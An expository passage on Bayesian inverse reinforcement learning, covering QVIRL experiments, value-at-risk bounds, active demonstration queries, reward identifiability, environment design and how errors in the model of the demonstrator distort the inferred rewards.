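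On random grids, the expert gave a five-step demonstration from each requested state, for up to 30 requests. The policies learned with QVIRL improved almost as quickly as those learned with ValueWalk. AVRIL's policies stopped improving after about ten requests, even though the experimenters computed Q-values for it by sampling rewards from its posterior and planning for each one.

In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one complete demonstration and could request ten-step segments starting from any of 100 candidate states. It learned substantially faster with this rule for choosing among them than with random requests, and a second rule that aims to reduce the risk of a poor policy worked as well. The experiment required a simulation modified to start from any requested state, which a human pilot could rarely do.

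### Simulated experts and missing data

Every expert in these tests was a program that chose its actions using the softmax that QVIRL assumes, with the same β. The calibration results therefore show that the approximation works when the model of the expert is correct, but they provide no evidence about human demonstrators.

In one experiment, Bajgar and colleagues simulated experts at four levels of competence on grids and ran QVIRL for each expert with each of the four values of β. With one demonstration, QVIRL predicted the best action more accurately when β was set below its true value, which treats the expert as less reliable. With 15 demonstrations, using the correct value mattered more. Overall, a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate. All the simulated experts followed a softmax, so the experiment does not cover people who make systematic mistakes.

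QVIRL also requires a short list of possible actions, because computing the likelihood and the maximum involves going through every action. A robot arm that can apply any force at each joint has no such list. ValueWalk has the same problem. The ValueWalk paper suggests sampling possible actions, which is practical only when an action consists of very few numbers.

In continuous environments, QVIRL usually estimates the expected value of the next state from the single outcome in the data. This is exact if actions have certain outcomes, but otherwise the implied reward depends partly on which outcome happened to occur. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 6. With γ = 0.9, its reward is 0.5, but the two outcomes imply rewards of 1.4 and −0.4. Their average is correct, but the KL term penalises the square of each implied reward's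 distance from the prior mean, so the spread increases the penalty. Training therefore favours Q-values that give an action's possible next states similar values.

The continuous version also needs a weight for the KL term. Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the two terms of the loss on a grid, but not with batches of data from an unlimited number of states. The chosen weight affects how wide the posterior is.

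Finally, QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data. If it has only expert demonstrations, its uncertainty estimates for states the expert never visited are only the network's extrapolations, yet those are the states where a user most needs a warning. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding other transitions, for example by letting the partly trained policy act in the environment. This is easy in a simulator but can't be done with the hospital records that AVRIL was designed for.

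## Uses of the posterior, and errors that faster computation leaves

ValueWalk and QVIRL make a good posterior over rewards practical to compute, at least for modest problems. Such a posterior is useful because the policy with the best average result can also be dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lawn or go round it. After the demonstrations, it gives 90 per cent probability to a reward under which crossing is better by 1, because it saves time. It gives the other 10 per cent to a reward under which crossing is worse by 5, because the owner wants to protect the grass. The expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for crossing and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going round, so planning with the posterior mean sends the robot across. So does planning with the MAP reward. A cautious owner may prefer the detour, which never loses more than 1, but neither the mean nor the MAP reward contains the information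 needed to choose it.

### A bound on how badly a policy may do

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum turn this idea into a bound for any policy π, however it was obtained. They compute the loss V*(R) − Vπ(R) for every reward R sampled from the posterior. The 95 per cent value at risk is the smallest number that at least 95 per cent of these losses do not exceed. In the lawn example, it is 5 for crossing and 1 for going round.

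A finite sample gives only an estimate of this number, so they go slightly further up the sorted list. For N samples, a level α and 95 per cent confidence, they take the loss at position

Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, this is the 961st loss instead of the 950th. The formula assumes independent samples, but samples from a random walk are correlated. If the effective sample size is only 100, the right position is the 99th out of 100. The bound also needs a fixed reward scale, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every loss by ten without changing the optimal policy. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by using linear rewards and requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

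They tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight types of terrain and an optimal expert. They compared it with an earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which relies only on matching the expert's feature totals. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the true loss on average, and how often it was valid.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
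| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so Syed and Schapire's older bound is uninformative even after nine demonstrations. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the value-at-risk bound is with one. However, Syed and Schapire's bound holds for any reward weights, whereas the value-at-risk bound depends on the prior and the model of the expert. The test met the conditions for both bounds, since the true weights were random and the prior was uniform.

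Brown and Niekum also ranked three driving policies from one demonstration of safe driving. Value at risk put them in the correct order, with 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe policy last, because the demonstrator had used all the lanes equally and collisions were too rare to affect the bound much.

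### Choosing which demonstration to ask for

A learner can use the posterior to find the states where its policy is risky and ask the expert for help there. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum compute the value at risk separately for each starting state, ask the expert for the right action in the riskiest one, update the posterior and repeat. They stop when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold for every starting state. On 8 by 8 grids, this reduced the loss faster than asking about random states. It also beat a rule that Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009, which asks about the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain.

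In another version, the robot acts out a trajectory and a person marks the good and bad parts. An older method that calculates the expected information from each answer learned more per question in this version, but it took 866 seconds to choose a question, while the risk rule took 0.01 seconds. Brown, Cui and Niekum also gave demonstrations themselves by driving a simulated car with a keyboard. As they supplied more driving, the questions shifted to rare situations they had not yet demonstrated. This shift is desirable, but without a known reward they could not measure how much the questions helped.

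*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows with examples that all these rules can choose badly. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1. The first action is clearly best, but the expert's exact probability of choosing it is uncertain, so the 2009 rule may select this state before one where the best action is in doubt. The risk rule can fail because a high value at risk in one state may come from uncertainty about the best action many steps later, in which case a question about the first state reveals little. A 2023 rule by Kweon and colleagues selects states where the expert's actions are hard to predict. If the environment contains a jail that no action can leave, all actions there are equally good, so the expert's choice stays unpredictable and the rule keeps selecting the jail even though the answers provide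 no information.

Bajgar and colleagues instead start from the guarantee they want. A policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. In each state, they compare the learner's action with every alternative and give the comparison one of three labels:

- "correct" if the alternative is no better;
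- "approximately correct" if it is better by less than ε(1 − γ);
- "not correct" if it is better by ε(1 − γ) or more.

The factor 1 − γ appears because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to a discounted total of ε over an infinite horizon. The learner does not know the labels, but each posterior sample of Q-values implies a full set of them. The method simulates demonstrations from each possible starting state and picks the state whose demonstration should provide the most information about the labels.

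The proof that this works has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition yet, there must be a state where the learner's action has a substantial chance of being clearly wrong. The expert would behave differently there depending on whether the action is right, so watching the expert provides at least a certain minimum of information. Since the labels contain only a finite amount of information, the process has to end. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

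4 log 3 × |S|² |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

for |S| states and |A| actions. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a 10 by 10 grid with β = 4, a version of the method met the same condition within 50 questions. The theorem therefore shows that the method cannot get stuck, but it is no help in planning how many demonstrations to collect.

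Bajgar and colleagues call this the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes, which is true for softmax experts and for guarantees about the learned policy's loss. But Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already bounded the number of questions for a simpler kind of fallible expert, who picks each best action with one probability and each other action with a lower one. Their method chooses among a finite list of candidate rewards.

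In experiments, the new method's advantage was less consistent than the theory might suggest. The version that succeeded on the 10 by 10 grid weights each state by how often the policy visits it, which mattered because the agent could start in only two places. Without this weighting, the method did about as well as the risk rule. The risk rule also roughly matched the new methods on an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere. All the experts were simulated, and the learner knew their β.

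### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

All these methods ask about states in one fixed environment, and some differences between rewards never show up there. An example is the reshaping by a function Φ of the state, which earlier made the cleaning robot push at a jammed door:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new optimal Q-values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). To check this, put them into the Bellman equation for R′. The value of each next state is now V*(s′) − Φ(s′), so the right-hand side is

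R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) [V*(s′) − Φ(s′)].

The terms in Φ(s′) cancel, leaving Q*(s,a) − Φ(s), as claimed. Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in state s equally, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Every demonstration therefore has the same probability under R′ as under R, for any β.

For a known β, no other change has this effect. If two rewards lead to the same softmax probabilities, their Q-values in each state s can differ only by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for all actions. Calculating the rewards from the Q-values by subtraction, as ValueWalk does, then gives the formula for R′.

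*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a more general version for rewards that also depend on the next state. Such a reward can also be raised for one possible next state and lowered for another, as long as the average stays the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the corresponding result for the maximum causal entropy expert and counts the unknowns. A reward for each state and action has |S| × |A| numbers, and the expert's policy determines |S| × (|A| − 1) of them, so one number per state remains free. On a grid with 144 cells and four actions, unlimited data leaves 144 of the 576 numbers undetermined.

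The 2007 form, with one reward per state, usually leaves less freedom, because most choices of Φ would make the reward depend on the action. For the cleaning robot, the only freedom left is to add a constant to every reward. More freedom remains for a robot on a chessboard that must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white square doesn't change how routes from the same starting square compare, because they all alternate between the colours in the same order.

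A deadline can remove some of this ambiguity. On its last step, an agent considers only the immediate reward, and on the step before, it looks one step further ahead. Changes in behaviour as time runs out therefore help separate immediate from future rewards. According to Cao and colleagues, Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that these changes can determine the reward up to a constant when actions have deterministic outcomes. The agent must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, which is impossible on the chessboard.

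### Where the posterior repeats the prior

Only the prior can distinguish a reward from its reshaped versions, and the cleaning robot example shows how much this can matter. In this example, the robot's four rewards, for staying or moving in the hall or at the dock, have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. γ is 0.9, β is 1, and the observer watches the robot forever.

The observer then knows the robot's action probabilities perfectly, but the posterior for the reward for staying at the dock still has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.50, although the true reward is 1. This uncertainty does no harm in the original building, where every remaining candidate reward function leads to the same policy. It does matter if the door from the hall jams, because the posterior gives a 23 per cent probability to rewards under which the robot should then leave its charger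 and push at the door forever. With a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, that probability would be 47 per cent. No amount of watching in the original building would change either number.

A posterior is still better than a single reward here, because it shows that the robot's best policy in the new building is uncertain. But the 23 per cent figure depends on the prior, so a user would be mistaken to read it as something the observer learned from the robot.

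### Learning from a changed environment

Watching the robot in the building with the jammed door, combined with the observations from the original building, would determine all four rewards up to a constant. With the door jammed, pushing and waiting in the hall lead to the same place, so the robot would do one more often only if its immediate reward were higher. The robot does both equally often, which rules out any special reward for moving in the hall.

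Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant unless some non-constant reshaping in one matches a non-constant reshaping in the other. They warn that when two environments nearly fail this condition, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can cause large errors in the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of data. If people compared every possible pair of short recordings often enough, and their mistakes followed the softmax exactly, the comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step.

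Someone still has to decide which environment to try next. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one where even the best policy for the current posterior has the highest expected loss:

the largest, over environments T, of the smallest, over policies π, of E[V*(R,T) − Vπ(R,T)]

Suppose the cleaning robot's observer assigns equal probability to the true reward and to the reshaped version that gives a reward of 4.5 for every move towards the dock. In the original building, one policy is optimal for both, so the expected loss is 0. With the door jammed and the robot starting at the dock, leaving is worth 1 under the true reward and 36.5 under the other, while staying is worth 10 and 5. Leaving minimises the expected loss, which is 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5. The rule therefore selects the building with the jammed door,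 where the robot's behaviour will reveal the most. It does not select environments where every policy does equally badly, because no policy has a loss there.

When a maze with three goals and several lava squares has a fixed layout, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the observer never learns about the others. After demonstrations in three mazes chosen by the rule, Kleine Buening and colleagues recovered the positions of all the goals and most of the lava. The Bayesian version of the method works only for small, tabular problems, and a version for larger ones replaces the posterior with an ad hoc belief built from point estimates.

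Moving furniture or closing a door is often easy, but redesigning a hospital to learn what its doctors value is impractical. Changing the environment also helps only with ambiguity about the reward function. It assumes that the expert follows the same behavioral model in every environment, and real experts may not follow that model at all.

### A wrong β

The softmax model requires a value for β, which the observer usually has to guess. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition for when a modelling error, such as a wrong β, is harmless. If the expert's behaviour under each reward R is exactly what the model predicts for some altered reward t(R), then with unlimited data the observer will infer t(R) or another reward for which the model predicts the same behaviour. The error does no harm to planning if t never changes the ranking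 of policies.

A wrong β passes this test. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, the inferred rewards are half their true size, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Halving the rewards also halves every loss, so a policy with a true value at risk of 1.5 would be estimated at 0.75 and wrongly meet a safety threshold of 1. The unchanged ranking also depends on the rewards being free to shrink, whereas Brown and Niekum fix their size.

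Brown and Niekum tested how β affects their bounds on the loss when the expert takes a random action 20 per cent of the time. With β between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate. With β = 50, they often fell below the true loss, because the observer took the expert's mistakes for deliberate choices. Raising β also made the bounds tighter, so someone who prefers the tighter of two bounds may well choose the wrong one.

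### Errors that are not noise

People also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes. They put off unpleasant tasks, plan only a few steps ahead and forget things. Orsini and colleagues (2021, cited by Skalse and Abate) found detectable differences between human demonstrations and data simulated with the standard models.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. For example, consider an expert who makes a single decision between left and right. If the expert goes left 51 per cent of the time, a softmax model of the expert implies that left is better. If a slight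 bias changes this to 49 per cent, the same model implies that right is better. The behaviour has hardly changed, but the two inferred rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1.

In this example, however, an apprentice who makes the wrong choice loses very little, because with β = 1 a 51 per cent preference corresponds to a difference of only 0.04 in reward. The distance ignores the size of rewards by design. The conditions are also strict, because they must hold for every possible reward, and many actual biases may do less damage than the worst case. Still, there is no guarantee that the loss will stay small when the reward is used in a new environment.

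Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more fundamental objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Someone who goes home every evening may want to be at home and plan well, want to be anywhere else but consistently choose what they want least, or want nothing and go home automatically.

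Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude the strange ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. A planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward, combined with a reward of zero, is only slightly more complex than that description. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Observing the person in more environments does not help either, because a planner can be perverse in all of them.

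Armstrong and Mindermann's formal results depend on the computer language used to measure simplicity, and they can only argue that the results hold for any "reasonable" language. Their argument also does not rule out Bayesian IRL, which excludes the perverse planner by assuming from the start that β is positive, so that better actions are more likely. They accept that such assumptions can make inference possible, and that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when others are acting irrationally. But an observer cannot learn all of these assumptions from behaviour. Evans and colleagues, for example, infer a person's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning, but they have to decide in advance which biases to consider.

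### People who demonstrate in order to teach

Demonstrators may also depart from the model because they want to help. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 60 people moving through a small grid. Some only had to do the task, while others had to show it to a partner who did not know the rewards.

One experiment had three possible goals. When several routes to a goal were equally short, people showing the task chose the one that ruled out the other goals on 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for people only doing the task. In the other experiment, some tile colours were safe and others took away points. People showing the task went back and forth between different safe colours. They returned to already visited cells an average of 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for people only doing the task.

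The softmax model treats such detours as mistakes, yet a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. A route across many safe tiles provides evidence about more colours than the shortest route does. However, Ho and colleagues had told the algorithm that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without that restriction, it might have inferred a positive reward for orange tiles when someone kept walking back and forth over them. Teaching can therefore help an observer with the wrong model, but the experiment doesn't show that it always will.

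### When more data makes the bound worse

More data brings the posterior closer to the truth if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the posterior narrows just as fast around a reward that may be false. Suppose a person's true reward is higher by 1 for exercising in the evening than for watching television, but out of habit the person watches television on 60 per cent of evenings. The observer assumes β = 1 and gives equal prior probability to two rewards, one in which exercise is better by 1 and one in which television is. As the observer sees more evenings, the posterior concentrates on the television reward, which is false.

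Under the softmax, the person chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time. Each evening of television therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the television reward by 2.7, and each evening of exercise divides them by 2.7. The table shows the observer's beliefs after different numbers of evenings, and the value at risk per evening of a policy that always chooses television. That policy's true loss is 1 per evening.

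| Evenings | Television / exercise | Probability of the true reward | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 / 4 | 12% | 1 |
| 20 | 12 / 8 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 50 | 30 / 20 | 0.005% | 0 |
| 100 | 60 / 40 | 2 in a billion | 0 |

The bound is correct after ten evenings but wrong after twenty, and further data only makes the observer more certain. At this point the risk-aware learner would stop querying, and the policy would meet the PAC condition for δ = 0.05. Both the stopping rule and the PAC condition depend on the posterior, so neither can reveal that the posterior is wrong. A better sampler would not help, because these posteriors are exact.

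Raising the level to 99 per cent delays the failure by only a few evenings. Setting β to 0.1 makes the same change in belief take ten times as many evenings, but does not prevent it. Considering more rewards does not help either. If the observer allows any difference between the two options, a preference of 0.41 for television predicts exactly 60 per cent, so the model fits the record perfectly and gives no sign of error.

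Including the habit in the model does help. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that habit makes television seem better by 2 than it really is, whatever the person prefers. A person who prefers exercise but has the habit then behaves exactly like one who prefers television and doesn't have the habit. As data accumulate, these become the only two explanations left, and the probability that exercise is better settles at 10 per cent. The value at risk of always choosing television stays at 1, which is correct. But the 10 per cent comes entirely from the prior, and watching the person on more such evenings will never change it. The observer would need other evidence, such as what the person says about those evenings afterwards.
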